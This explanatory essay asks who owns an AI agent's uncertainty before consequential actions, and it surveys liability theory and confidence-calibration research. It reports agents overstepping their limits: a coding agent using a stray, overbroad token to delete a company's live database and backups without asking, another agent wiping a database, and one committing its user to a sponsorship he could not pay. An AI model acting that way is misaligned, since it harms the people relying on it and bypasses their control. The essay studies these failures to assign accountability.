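# Who owns an AI agent's uncertainty before it takes a consequential action

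## What does it mean to own an agent's uncertainty?

An AI agent is an AI system that uses tools to act, for instance by sending messages, changing records or making payments. Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) notes in its *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) that there is no consensus definition. Agents usually plan and take several steps towards a goal that a user has set, often while something relevant is still in doubt. This doubt often matters little, but it matters more before a consequential action, one whose failure would be costly, hard to reverse or harmful to someone else. Someone then has to notice the doubt, and someone has to decide whether to go ahead. It is not obvious whether the agent, its user, its maker or someone else should do this.

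### The PocketOS deletion

On 24 April 2026 a coding agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, a small American company that provides car rental firms with software for reservations, payments and vehicle tracking. The agent was Anysphere's Cursor, running Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6. PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, published an account the next day, *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*. He writes that the agent was working on a routine task in the company's staging environment, a test copy of the system where mistakes are supposed to be harmless. It hit a credential mismatch and tried to fix it by deleting a volume, a unit of storage at PocketOS's cloud provider, Railway.

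To do that, the agent needed an API token, a digital key, and it found one in a file unrelated to its task. Crane had created the token to add and remove web domains, but it also gave access to everything else in the Railway account. Railway's programming interface deleted volumes on a single request, with no confirmation step. The whole process took nine seconds and deleted the live database along with its backups, which were stored on the same volume.

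The next morning, a Saturday, people arrived to collect rental cars from firms that no longer had a record of them. Crane restored a three-month-old backup and spent the day rebuilding bookings from payment histories and calendars. The loss turned out to be temporary because Railway also kept disaster backups offsite. Its chief executive told ABC News that the company restored the data 30 minutes after connecting with Crane (Leib, 2026, *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database*). Crane wrote his account before that, when he still believed three months of reservations were gone.

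When Crane asked the agent to explain itself, it replied that it had guessed the deletion would affect staging only, had not checked whether the two environments shared the volume, and "should have asked you first". This reply is weak evidence of what went on before the deletion, though many readers took it as a confession, because a model generates such text from patterns in its training data and the conversation in front of it. Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* raises the same caution. But we can check part of what the reply lists without trusting the agent. In Railway's *Postgress volume lost* (2026), a support thread about another customer's deletion eleven days earlier, an employee quotes the documentation for the same command, which will "permanently delete the volume and all its data". The employee adds that the 48-hour recovery window covered only deletions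 through Railway's dashboard, so a program's deletion had no such window, and the agent could have looked this up.

The agent could also have asked before deleting the data. Handing a decision to a person before acting is called escalation, and here it would have taken one message. Crane was monitoring the agent at the time but could do nothing to stop the deletion, according to the accountancy body ICAEW.

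The parties disagree about who gave the agent the power to delete the database. Some critics blamed PocketOS for allowing too much access. Crane replied, "Didn't give it access, it found it", as quoted in Information Age. He blames Railway, whose tokens he says nobody could restrict. Abdelwahab, responding for Railway in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, says tokens limited to a single workspace, project or environment did exist. But he concedes that the setup process did not make the choice obvious and that the easiest path gave more access than the work required. Those tokens limit where a program may act. Apart from a login scheme for outside apps, Abdelwahab lists none that would limit it to one kind of operation, such as managing domains, so he does not fully answer Crane's complaint.

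IMDA distinguishes an agent's action-space (what its tools and permissions let it do) from its autonomy (how far it decides for itself how to pursue a goal). The stray token greatly enlarged the agent's action-space, but nobody at PocketOS knew this, so nobody reconsidered its autonomy. Crane created the token without knowing what it permitted, Railway made that easy to do, and Anysphere supplied an agent able to run commands with whatever credentials it found. None of them had decided to let the agent delete the live database. *The Agent Incident Registry* (2026), a catalogue of 487 events, treats this as the general pattern, in which agent failures arise when a model's behaviour combines with credentials, tool access and delegated authority.

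PocketOS was not an isolated case. *Replication of Agentic Security Events* (Wang, Alam et al., 2026) covers reports of agent incidents from January 2025 to October 2026 and identifies 72 that caused real-world harm. In 62 of them, no attacker was involved, and the agent missed an ordinary hazard while doing routine work. Most often, it acted on the wrong target (23 of the 72 cases) or took a drastic step that a human process would have limited or held for confirmation (21).

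The researchers then rebuilt incidents offline, each alongside a control that lacked only the suspected cause. One rebuild is based on a July 2025 case in which Replit's coding agent wiped a customer's live database. In the rebuild, the agent has a bug to fix and would naturally run the test suite to check its work, but the tests erase a database that the live site also uses. In the control, the tests use a temporary database. Across 108 rebuilds, five models caused the reported harm in 18% to 33% of runs with the hazard and in at most 1% of runs without it. The higher rates don't show how often agents cause harm in real work, because every one of those runs contained a hazard. Newer models may also do better. On a subset of 63 rebuilds, Claude Sonnet 5.5 caused harm in 12% of runs, compared with 15% to 35% for the other five models.

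### Four kinds of uncertainty

An agent can be unsure about the facts, what its user wants, what it is authorised to do, and how far an action's effects reach. All four kinds of uncertainty were present at PocketOS.

| Uncertainty about | Open question at PocketOS | What could have settled it |
|---|---|---|
| The facts | Did the staging and live systems share this volume? | A check of the volume's ID |
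| What the user wants | Did Crane want the mismatch fixed at the price of a deletion? | Crane |
| What the agent is authorised to do | Did finding a working token entitle the agent to delete storage with it? | Crane, or a written rule |
| How far the effects reach | Would the backups and the rental firms' bookings go too? | Railway's documentation for the backups, Crane for the bookings |

For an agent choosing its next step, it is more practical to sort doubts by who or what could settle them. Statisticians more often divide uncertainty into aleatoric (chance in the thing itself) and epistemic (gaps in what one knows), but that division is of limited help in making this choice. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) points out that it does not distinguish when to query a service again from when to undo several steps.

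*Clarify the User or Verify the World?* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) builds an agent on this idea. In the paper's example, a customer wants a "later" flight. An agent that only looks things up will find every available flight and still book the wrong one, because no database records what the customer meant by "later". If the agent only asks questions, it will pester the customer for a ticket number it could have retrieved itself.

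To tell the two situations apart, their method has a model propose several readings of the user's goal and, for each reading, a probability for every possible next action. It then measures the entropy of these distributions, which is zero when one action has all the probability and grows as the probability spreads out. Write H(average) for the entropy of the distribution averaged over all readings, and mean H for the average of the entropies within each reading. Then:

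H(average) = [H(average) − mean H] + mean H

The part in brackets is large when different readings of the goal lead to different actions, so the agent should ask the user. Mean H is large when the agent would be unsure what to do even if the goal were fixed, so it should gather information about the world. The method tests for doubt about the goal first, since what is worth looking up may depend on what the user wants.

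Li and colleagues also classified 19,022 steps from a benchmark of simulated retail and airline customer service. The information at issue lay in the world in 89.1% of them and with the user in 10.9%. An agent that responds to doubt only by questioning its user would therefore mostly be asking the wrong party, at least in jobs like these, where the records are complete and the policies are written down. The proportions would probably differ in a vaguer job. "The world" here includes policy constraints and the validity of an action as well as plain facts, so it combines most of what the table above separates.

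Authorisation deserves its own row because looking at the world can give a misleading answer about it. At PocketOS the token worked, but that did not establish permission for the deletion. *The Vulnerability With No CVE* (Salomon, Shaked and Noga, 2026) distinguishes an agent's effective authority, which is what it can actually bring about, from its mandate, which is the record of what it is supposed to do, assembled from instructions, tickets and policies. That record may support a proposed action, contradict it or leave its status unknown, and an unknown status calls for review. The rule that the PocketOS agent later quoted against itself prohibits destructive "git commands" (git is a tool for tracking versions of code) unless the user requests them. Deleting a storage volume through Railway is not a git command, so a literal reading of the rule could have left the deletion's status unknown,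 and it would still have needed a person's review. General definitions of uncertainty tend to miss this kind of doubt. For example, the survey *Generalizability of Large Language Model-Based Agents* (2025) defines an agent's uncertainty as its degree of confidence in its reading of instructions, its planning or the outcomes of its actions, and does not mention permission.

Salomon and colleagues also describe three developers who had switched off approval prompts because the prompts slowed them down. Two of their agents then deleted tables from live database systems. The tables turned out to be scratch copies that the developers meant to rebuild, so no data was lost. But nothing in the setup distinguished a scratch table from a vital one before the command ran, so a good outcome like this one is poor evidence that anyone had dealt with the uncertainty. Salomon and colleagues work for a security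 company and have anonymised the case, so outsiders cannot check it.

Experiments by Wang and colleagues suggest that doubt about how far an action's effects reach is worth separating from other doubts about facts. They attached a warning to each tool output that named the hazard and its consequence, for example that running the tests drops the live database. Harm fell for all five models, to 2% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. With a note of the same length that did not mention the hazard, harm stayed between 83% and 98%. Most of the harm also remained when the note gave the fact without its consequence. The models could often act sensibly when told what would happen, but they did not work it out from the fact alone.

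An agent's residual uncertainty is the doubt that remains after it has made the checks available to it. Much of the doubt at PocketOS was not residual, because nobody had yet tried to reduce it.

### Four duties

Owning an agent's uncertainty can mean having to detect it, having to disclose it, deciding whether to accept the risk, or answering for the result. These are separate duties, and different parties can hold them. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) similarly lists authority, responsibility and accountability separately among the things a delegator transfers. *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (2026) models delegation as a network in which each link carries goals, context, authority and accountability from one party to another. If these are distinct, one can pass to another party without the others. At PocketOS, the agent got its authority through a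 forgotten file, while Crane remained accountable.

The agent need not be the only one to detect uncertainty. Railway's software could have flagged that the volume was in use, and Crane complains that it did not. An agent's reported confidence is useful only if it is well calibrated, meaning that actions given 90% confidence turn out right 90% of the time. Disclosure also has to reach someone who can still act on it. The PocketOS agent disclosed its doubts quite fully, but only after the data was gone.

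Accepting a risk is the duty an agent most easily takes over by default, simply by acting. Salomon and colleagues propose that a named risk owner accept an ongoing risk for a fixed period, with a review date. The equivalent for a single action is an accountable person, the named human who may accept the action's risk and must answer for its outcome. Under IMDA's framework, humans remain accountable, and deleting a database is an example of a step that should wait for human approval.

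People who decided nothing can end up answering for the result. Crane had to face his customers, whose own customers were standing at rental counters. The AI Incident Database, a public catalogue, lists him as the deployer, the party that put the agent to work. *From Control Boundary to Insurance Claim* (2026), which works through the case as an insurer might, counts PocketOS's own lost data and revenue first, then possible claims from its customers, depending on their contracts. Railway recovered the data and changed its interface so that every deletion can be undone for 48 hours. Tom's Hardware had seen no statement from Cursor or Anthropic when it reported the recovery in *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026). Legal liability may be assigned differently.

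### The refund case

Most decisions that agents face have far lower stakes than deleting a company's database. Suppose a retailer's agent decides refunds, and it is 90% sure that a refund is due. A wrong decision costs $240, while asking a reviewer, a person who answers approval requests, costs $12 in time and delay.

If the agent has already made every check it can, the other 10% is residual uncertainty, and someone has to own it. The 90% is the agent's confidence about whether the refund is due. Whether the agent is authorised to settle the request on its own is a separate question, and higher confidence would not give it that authority. The reviewer is not necessarily the accountable person, because someone whose job is to click "approve" can settle a request without having the authority to accept a $240 loss on the retailer's behalf.

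## Who could own the uncertainty, and what speaks for each candidate?

The refund agent still has a one-in-ten chance of making a $240 mistake. Five parties could own some or all of this uncertainty: the agent, its user (here the customer asking for the refund), the reviewer, the retailer as deployer, and the developer that built the model or the agent product. Philosophers usually choose between such parties by asking who controlled the action and who knew the risk. Two further criteria concern costs: who benefits from the activity, and who can prevent or bear the loss most cheaply. No candidate does best on all four criteria and, according to an old argument, nobody meets the control and knowledge criteria when the machine can learn.

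### The responsibility gap

Matthias made that argument in *The responsibility gap* (2004). He starts from the usual rule that we can fairly hold people responsible only if they knew the relevant facts and could choose between alternatives. This rule gives clear answers for ordinary machines. The operating manual specifies what the device will do, so control passes from the manufacturer to the operator. If someone's candle burns the house down, they are responsible for the fire, but the manufacturer is responsible if the candle explodes.

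This arrangement fails when a machine learns in use. In one of Matthias's examples, a lift in an office tower adapts to the building's traffic by trial and error, and one day it leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, causing him or her to miss a meeting at great expense. The manufacturer could not have predicted this, because the lift had changed its own parameters since it left the factory. It also could not have removed such errors in advance, because a system that learns by trial and error has to make some. Supervision also fails when the machine has better information than its supervisor or works too fast to follow. Matthias concludes that nobody has enough control to take responsibility, and he calls these cases the responsibility gap. An AI agent can act in ways its maker did not expect even if it learns nothing in use, because the same model keeps receiving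 new instructions, files and tools.

The usual reply is that people chose the machine's task, permissions and deployment. Medsker and Virmani (2026) make this reply about agents in *The accountability vacuum*, an article in the Association for Computing Machinery's *AI Matters*. They define an accountability vacuum as a condition in which a system's capacity for consequential action exceeds the means of attributing responsibility and remedying harm. They give three causes: no single party controls every link in the causal chain, agents act faster than people can intervene, and existing norms are based on humans making decisions one after another. The first two were present at PocketOS, where three companies contributed to a deletion that took nine seconds.

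Medsker and Virmani partly blame the word "autonomous". Engineers call a system autonomous when it runs without a prompt at each step, whereas Kant used autonomy to mean the capacity to give oneself moral law. A company that attributes a failure to its system's "autonomous behaviour" blurs the two meanings and distracts from the people who set the permissions. Timaite and Castelle (2025), in *Agents Without Agency*, likewise see a potential incentive to persuade the public that models are "agentic", since this can shift blame away from companies and developers.

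This reply identifies people to question but does not show that they met Matthias's conditions. Crane, for instance, did not know what his token permitted.

A better reply concerns what a person must foresee to be responsible. Matthias asks for something close to a prediction of the particular error. In a footnote, he argues that statistical knowledge doesn't help settle who is responsible, because knowing that 97% of lifts run close to their best performance is no guarantee against errors. That may be right about one stranded executive, but a retailer sets a policy for thousands of refunds. If the agent's confidence is well calibrated, 1,000 refunds at 90% confidence will include about 100 mistakes, costing $24,000. The retailer can decide whether the savings are worth $24,000 without knowing which refunds will be wrong. If it goes ahead, it has knowingly accepted the risk.

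Yao (2026), in *Acting with AI*, discusses a legal version of this reply, in which courts ask whether a type of failure was foreseeable, not whether anyone could have foreseen the specific instance. Yao accepts that this can establish a duty of care but objects that it doesn't settle how to divide fault among several parties. The objection seems right, and it leaves a smaller problem than the one Matthias described. Several people could have known enough, and some of them may have relied on figures that were wrong.

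### Could the agent answer for its own mistakes?

The philosopher Luciano Floridi reaches a related problem by asking what kind of thing an AI agent is. In an interview with Public Seminar (2025), he compares AI to a dishwasher. A person and a machine can both get dishes clean, and nobody can tell from the clean dishes how they were washed. In his view, AI produces by statistical means what people produce by understanding. *Artificial Intelligence is Not Intelligent*, Moritz College of Law's announcement of a lecture by Floridi, calls this a decoupling of successful agency from intelligence.

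An agent without a mind is neither a person, who can be responsible, nor a simple tool, whose user is responsible. Giessler's seminar slides, *AI Agents & Autonomous Action* (2026), summarise what Floridi's 2025 account implies for blame. The agent caused the harm but cannot be responsible for it. The user intended the goal but not the harm, the operator configured the deployment but not the specific act, and the developer built the system but not this behaviour. On this account, the user, operator and developer are each responsible to some degree, but each share is too small to have any effect. Matthias, by contrast, finds nobody responsible. The difference matters in practice because an organisation can combine small shares of responsibility by naming an accountable person in advance.

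Floridi's comparison also helps explain why an agent can hold the duties to detect and disclose uncertainty. A warning that a refund looks doubtful is useful if it is accurate and arrives in time, whatever process produced it. The agent is often well placed to give one because it reads the customer's message and the order record before anyone else. But "duty" here means a job that people have given the agent. A smoke alarm has the job of detecting smoke, and whoever made or maintained it is responsible if it fails.

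Answering for an outcome requires more. Matthias draws on accounts in which responsible people can explain their intentions and beliefs when asked, or are fitting targets for resentment, gratitude and blame. The PocketOS agent produced an explanation, but nobody could rely on it. The refund agent has no money to repay $240 and no stake in the retailer's profits. Retraining might improve its behaviour, but the developer would have to do that.

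The best case against this view starts from companies, which people blame and courts fine even though they aren't human. In *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence*, List notes that companies and AI systems are both non-human, goal-directed agents that can make a difference to the social world. He tentatively defends the view that AI systems, like companies, could bear responsibility under certain conditions. Anyone who rejects this because AI systems have no feelings needs to explain why companies are different. Floridi's starting point is also disputed. *Contemporary Debates in the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* pairs his chapter with one by Nyholm, who considers it an open question whether AI systems are agents in any philosophically interesting sense.

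A company owns assets, and it contains people who suffer when it is fined and who can change how it works. The refund agent, like other agents today, has neither, and this difference has little to do with minds. Somebody could give the agent a fund or an insurance policy, but whoever paid for it would bear the loss. This answer depends on how people set up agents today, so it does not permanently rule out List's view. *Uncovering the gap* (Albareda, 2025) presents a dilemma in which either the responsibility gap is the familiar problem of many hands, where many people each contribute to a harm, or we have to accept that collective agents can be responsible. The problem of many hands better fits the refund agent.

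### The least-cost argument

The legal scholar Guido Calabresi argued that the law should minimize the combined cost of accidents and their prevention. The loss should therefore fall on the "cheapest cost avoider", the party able to avoid it at least cost, because that party will take every precaution that costs less than the harm it prevents. This gives a reason to make someone pay even when nobody is at fault. Matthias mostly treats moral and legal responsibility together, which makes the responsibility gap he describes look wider than it is, though he mentions that societies spread the cost of blameless accidents through taxes and insurance.

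The party that can prevent a harm most cheaply is not always the one that caused it. *Principles For Product Liability (With Application To AI)*, a post on the forum LessWrong, gives the example of steam trains that set fire to crops. If the cheapest precaution is for the farmer to plant clover, which burns less easily, it may make sense to put most of the liability on the farmer. The post then brings in Coase's theorem, which says that if the parties can bargain easily, it makes no difference to efficiency who is liable, because a liable railway would pay the farmer to plant clover. A retailer and a developer can bargain like this when they sign a contract, but a customer can hardly negotiate with either of them over an agent's error rate. Who is liable therefore matters much more when the harm falls on a customer.

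### The user, the reviewer, the deployer and the developer

**The user** sets the goal, and Yao says that usually the user controls the "what" and the agent controls the "how". The *New York Times* reported that Sebastian Heyneman asked an agent to get him a speaking slot, or at least some meetings, at the World Economic Forum in Davos. While he slept, it agreed to a sponsorship costing 24,000 Swiss francs, about $31,000. He said he could not pay, and eventually spent nearly 4,000 euros to attend. Heyneman had authorised the search for an opening in Davos and stood to benefit from it. But the agent chose the sponsorship without asking him, so he had little control over the step that caused the harm.

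Users can still deserve blame when they understand the risk. *How Existing Liability Frameworks Can Handle Agentic AI Harms* (Herbosch, 2025) argues that users' accountability should grow with their ability to make informed decisions, and gives the example of a doctor who relies on an AI tool while fully aware of its error rate. The policy organisation interface points to British law on self-driving cars, which shields users who have no effective control over how the vehicle drives. The retailer's customer is more like these users than like the doctor.

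**The reviewer** is the last person who could have stopped the action, which makes them seem like the obvious owner. But they control only the requests that reach them, know only what those requests show, and earn the same wage whatever the outcome. Segal (2026), in *The Cheapest Cost Avoider is Dead*, argues that Calabresi's test often picks out the most visible person, such as a physician or a loan officer, who has no meaningful control over the system-level risks behind the harm. Elish calls a person who absorbs the blame in this way a "moral crumple zone". *Legal Responsibilities Using Autonomous Agents For Artificial Intelligence* (2026) also describes an instinctive temptation to find a human scapegoat, since artificial systems cannot conventionally be held responsible for intentions. At $12 a check, reviewing every refund would also use up much of what the agent saves.

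**The deployer** has a stronger claim. The retailer decides what the agent may do, when it must ask and who reviews its requests. It also keeps the savings, sees how its refunds turn out, and can insure itself or absorb an occasional $240 loss. Bahidika (2026) proposes in *Agentic Accountability* that responsibility should follow control, and that failures nobody could have foreseen should fall on the party best placed to insure against them, typically the deployer. But a deployer can't inspect or retrain the model, and a small firm like PocketOS may understand little of what it has installed.

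**The developer** can do both. Herbosch regards the developer as generally the least-cost avoider, because it chooses the training data, design and safeguards, can spread the cost of safety through its prices, and may be the only party able to find or fix a defect. Improving the model's calibration would help every retailer that uses it. But the developer doesn't know that a mistake costs this retailer $240, and it can't choose the retailer's threshold. It may also avoid paying for the loss in practice. *How Should AI Liability Work?*, a 2025 essay, notes that software companies sell products "as-is" and disclaim liability in their contracts.

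Herbosch also expects developers to warn users about their systems' limitations, and Matthias doesn't rule out the same duty. In a footnote, he allows that a lift manufacturer might be responsible for selling lifts without properly advertising their dangers, even if it couldn't have predicted what a particular lift would do.

Segal would replace the cheapest cost avoider with the "best algorithmic risk governor", the party best placed to observe, evaluate and manage risk across the whole system. The idea builds on work by Calabresi and Jon Hirschoff, who looked for the party best able to weigh the costs of accidents against the costs of avoiding them. Segal's signs of such a party include control over training data, model architecture and monitoring, and a view of risk across a whole population of cases. This test is better for judging calibration, which nobody can assess from a single refund.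 But in the refund case the signs point to different parties, because the developer controls the training while the retailer may have the only records of which refunds were wrong.

| Candidate | Control over the refund | Knowledge of the risk | Benefit | Ability to prevent or bear the loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent | Pays or asks, within limits others set | Sees the request and the order, but may misjudge its own reliability | None | Can flag doubt cheaply, cannot pay |
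| User | Words the request | Knows what they meant, not how the agent works | The refund | Can clarify cheaply if asked |
| Reviewer | Can refuse what reaches them | Knows what the approval request shows | Wages | Can check for $12, cannot cover $240 |
| Deployer | Sets permissions and the threshold | Can track results over many refunds | Lower staff costs | Can monitor, insure or absorb |
| Developer | Trains the model and sets its defaults | Can test the model widely, but doesn't know each deployer's stakes | Revenue | Can improve calibration for every deployer |

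### One owner or several?

A simple proposal is to give one person all four duties, from detecting the uncertainty to answering for the result. Its main advantage is that nobody can shift the blame to somebody else. If Floridi is right about thin shares, dividing responsibility further could make matters worse, and *Legal Responsibilities Using Autonomous Agents For Artificial Intelligence* warns that in a system of many agents, a chain of responsibility may have no single end.

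It is hard to find anyone who could own the uncertainty. A person cannot detect doubt inside a process that takes seconds, and an agent that can detect it cannot answer for the outcome. Incentives are also a problem. A comment under *Principles For Product Liability (With Application To AI)* argues that holding any single party strictly liable removes the other parties' reason to take precautions. If the retailer always paid, the developer would have less reason to correct an overconfident model, unless retailers noticed and took their business elsewhere. If the developer always paid, the retailer could let the agent act on very weak evidence and keep the savings.

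Dividing the duties avoids this, provided each duty has a definite holder. The agent can detect and disclose uncertainty while a named person at the retailer accepts the risk and answers for it, much as a RACI chart separates the person who does the work from the person who owns the outcome. It makes sense for one person to both accept the risk and answer for it, since someone who can accept risks without answering for them has little reason to be careful. The named person would also have to answer for relying on the agent's warnings without checking them.

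Several parties may still have to pay. Yao points out that tort law, the law of compensation for wrongs, already has rules for this. Under comparative fault, a court divides the loss according to each party's share of the blame. Under joint and several liability, a victim can recover the whole loss from one party without waiting for the companies to agree on their shares, and that party can then seek contributions from the rest.

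### A mistake with three causes

Suppose a customer has bought two cameras for $240 each, and one was a final sale that can't be returned. The customer asks to return "the second one". The agent assumes this means the returnable camera, reports 90% confidence and refunds the $240, but the customer meant the final-sale camera. The retailer had told the agent to escalate only when its confidence was below 85%. The developer's model was also overconfident, because it is right 80% of the time when it reports 90% confidence on refunds like this.

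The customer, the developer and the retailer could each have prevented the mistake. The customer could have made a precise request. The developer could have calibrated the model, so that its confidence was 80% and the case was escalated. The retailer could have set the threshold above 90%, which would also have sent the case to the reviewer, who we assume would have decided it correctly. So we can't choose between the three by asking who caused the loss.

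The other criteria do better. The customer could have written a clearer message with almost no effort, but had no reason to know that the agent would guess. The agent could have asked which camera was meant, which would have taken less effort than involving the reviewer. Bahidika describes a similar scenario in which an agent misreads an ambiguous request and issues a refund that wasn't due. Bahidika holds the deployer mainly responsible for its threshold and approval rules, the developer secondarily responsible because models are known to handle ambiguity badly, and the user not responsible at all. In another scenario, a personal assistant with access to its user's bank account misdirects a payment after a vague instruction. Here Bahidika ranks the developer first, for accepting such permissions without requiring approval, and the user second, for granting them. The user's share therefore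 depends more on who granted the permissions than on how vague the instruction was. However, Bahidika offers these scenarios only as illustrations and gives no way to measure a share of control.

The retailer's threshold was a mistake even if the retailer trusted the model. Herbosch describes the Learned Hand test, under which a party is negligent only if preventing the harm would have cost less than the expected harm. At the model's reported 90% confidence, a $12 review would have prevented an expected loss of $24 (10% of $240). The model was overconfident, and the actual expected loss was $48. The retailer is at fault for ignoring the risk it could see, and the developer for hiding the rest, at least if it gave no warning that the model tended to be overconfident.

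These shares can change over time. When the agent is new, the retailer may have little evidence besides the developer's figures. Suppose it then audits 100 refunds made at 90% confidence and finds 20 mistakes. The retailer now has good evidence of its own that the model is overconfident, because a calibrated model would make 20 or more mistakes in only about one in 500 such samples, assuming the mistakes are independent. If the person who set the threshold still leaves it at 85%, the retailer can no longer blame much of the next loss on the developer's model.

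## Can an agent tell how unsure it is?

After its audit, the retailer can correct for the agent's overconfidence by reading 90% as 80%. But the corrected figure doesn't show which refunds are wrong, and the retailer needs to know that to check some refunds and let the rest through. Useful confidence has to match the agent's results on average and be higher when the agent is right than when it is wrong.

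### Calibration and discrimination

Calibration measures only how closely an agent's confidence matches how often it is right. Discrimination measures how well that confidence separates right actions from wrong ones. An agent can have either without the other. Suppose three agents each decide 1,000 refund requests and get 800 of them right.

| Agent | Confidence it reports | Calibration error | AUROC |
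|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80% on every refund | 0 | 0.50 |
| B | 99% on the 800 right ones, 95% on the 200 wrong ones | 0.20 | 1.00 |
| C | 95% on 500 refunds (475 right), 65% on the other 500 (325 right) | 0 | 0.73 |

Calibration error here is the average gap between reported confidence and the actual success rate, weighted by the number of refunds at each confidence level. AUROC, the usual measure of discrimination, is the chance that a randomly chosen correct refund has higher confidence than a randomly chosen incorrect one, with ties counting as half. It is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect separation.

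Agent A is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't help a reviewer choose which refunds to check. Checking a random half of its refunds will find about 100 of the 200 mistakes, whereas checking the less confident half of C's refunds finds 175. B's figures are badly wrong as probabilities, since every refund at "95%" is a mistake, but a retailer that knew this could catch them all.

Calibration is much the easier of the two to repair. Once the retailer has audited enough refunds, it can relabel B's 95% as 0%. Relabelling can't help with A, because A gives every refund the same number. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents*, a survey by Moule Lin and colleagues, reports an experiment that shows how misleading a good calibration score can be. A small model, Llama-3.1-8B, did simulated household tasks in the ALFWorld benchmark and estimated its chance of success at every step. Its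 forecasts had an AUROC of 0.293, so it tended to be more confident in the runs that failed. Standard recalibration cut the calibration error to below 0.001, but only by replacing nearly every forecast with the average success rate. The AUROC was then 0.498, about the same as guessing, because the forecasts were now nearly all the same, like agent A's.

### Ways of estimating uncertainty

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and it assigns a probability to each possible next token. The simplest confidence score multiplies the probabilities of the tokens it chose. This makes long texts score low, so researchers often take the geometric mean instead. These scores need no extra computation, but the company running the model has to reveal the probabilities. *Uncertainty Quantification in LLM Agents* (Oh, Park and colleagues, 2026), a second survey of the field,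 notes that most frontier models don't provide them consistently.

Token probabilities also measure something slightly different from the chance of being right. A model splits probability between "Paris" and "It's Paris" although they are the same answer. Similarly, when an agent has several equally good next steps, each may get a low probability.

Another method is to ask the model how confident it is. This works with any model and adds about a line of text per step, but there is no theoretical reason for the stated confidence to match the results. Matsnev (2026) suggests in *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* that an agent already committed to an action tends to justify it instead of criticising it.

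A third method runs the agent several times and measures how far the runs agree. It needs no special access, but it takes a lot of computation, since five samples at each of 20 steps means 100 generations. A whole run that pays out money or deletes a file also can't be repeated unless somebody builds a simulated copy of the system. And agreement may only mean that the agent makes the same mistake every time. If the refund agent always misreads "the second one" as the returnable camera, ten samples will agree on the wrong camera.

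These methods mostly came from work on single answers, and a growing group of methods tries to carry uncertainty from one step to the next. One of them is RUPA, which Ma, Cao and colleagues (2026) present in *From Sequence to Structure*. It draws a graph of the run in which each step links back to earlier steps that it depends on, for example because it repeats an action or responds to an error message. The risk at step t is then

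R(t) = U(t) + H(t)

where U(t) is the step's own uncertainty and H(t) is what it inherits from earlier steps, with strong and recent links counting for more. For the model's own steps, U(t) comes from token probabilities. For tool results, it comes from signs such as failed calls and empty responses. A final step that looks confident can therefore still get a high risk score if it rests on a shaky early one.

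| Method | Access needed | Extra cost | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token probabilities | The model's output probabilities | None | Depends on wording and on how one combines the steps |
| Stated confidence | Any model | About a line of text per step, or one extra call per run | Overconfidence |
| Agreement among samples | Any model, and a safe way to repeat the run | Several times the original run | Blind to mistakes the agent makes every time |
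| Carrying uncertainty between steps (RUPA) | Output probabilities and a full record of the run | Building and scoring the graph | Relies on the same token probabilities |

Developers can also train a separate estimator, but this requires past runs labeled as right or wrong, and often access to the model's internal state. *Confidence Reasoning Graphs* (2026) describes a method that needs neither and can score a single run. The paper reports better calibration than stated confidence across several benchmarks.

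### How well the estimates work

The clearest evidence of overconfidence comes from Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*. They gave three models 100 programming tasks from SWE-bench Pro, a benchmark of substantial changes to real software. A second copy of the same model estimated the chance of success before the work began, with read access to the code, and again after seeing the finished change.

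| Model | Tasks solved | Average confidence afterwards | AUROC before | AUROC afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 35% | 73% | 0.62 | 0.58 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 61% | 0.64 | 0.55 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 77% | 0.53 | 0.51 |

All three were far too confident, and their confidence barely distinguished successes from failures. Seeing the finished work didn't improve their estimates and may have made them worse. In one case, the model first estimated a 45% chance of success, on the grounds that the right setting probably couldn't be found without outside documentation. After reading a plausible-looking change, it raised its estimate to 82%, but the change failed. With only 100 tasks, however, the differences between the "before" and "afterwards" columns could be due to chance.

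Kaddour and colleagues also told the reviewing copy to look for bugs before giving its confidence. This roughly doubled the cost, from $0.23 to $0.52 a task, and cut GPT-5.2-Codex's calibration error from 0.42 to 0.30. But that model's confidence fell about equally on good and bad work, so it got no better at telling them apart. Simple recalibration reduced the error to 0.01, but couldn't improve discrimination either. For the other two models, confidence fell more on failures than on successes, as it should, though the sample was again too small to be sure.

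Customer service is closer to the refund case. Oh and colleagues tested GPT-4.1 and Kimi-K2.5 on τ²-bench, in which an agent deals with a simulated customer and a company's database. They scored whole runs by token probabilities and by stated confidence. AUROC ranged from 0.47 to 0.69, and many results were close to 0.5, the level of random guessing.

Bouchard and Chauhan (2026), in *Beyond Single-Turn Confidence*, made a broader comparison, with five models (four of them small) and 478 tasks from τ²-bench and another tool-use benchmark. For each task they recorded one main run and three more for comparison. When the best score of each type is used for each model and dataset, the average AUROC is 0.63 for token probabilities, 0.69 for a model judging its own transcript, and 0.71 for checking whether repeated runs used the same actions. Having the model judge its transcript took one extra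 call and did almost as well as comparing actions, which took three extra runs. These averages are optimistic because the best scores were picked after seeing the results, and a retailer would have to choose in advance.

How well an uncertainty score works can depend heavily on which turns it covers. For one model on telecom support tasks, a token-probability score had an AUROC of 0.73 when averaged over all turns, but 0.23 when taken from the first turn alone. Checking whether repeated runs reached the same outcome also worked badly in some cases. Its AUROC was 0.34 for a model that solved only 11% of the telecom tasks, since it was mostly comparing failures with other failures.

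Ma and colleagues report that RUPA had the highest average AUROC across three benchmarks for each of six open models. The gains were modest. For MiniMax-M2.7, RUPA averaged 0.718 and the best rival method averaged 0.694. Replacing the real links between steps with random ones lowered RUPA's average for that model to 0.681, which suggests that the links carry information. But the choice of model mattered more than the choice of method, since RUPA's averages ranged from 0.58 to 0.86 across models. A rival clearly beat RUPA in one case, by 0.72 to 0.58 for GPT-OSS-120B on τ²-bench.

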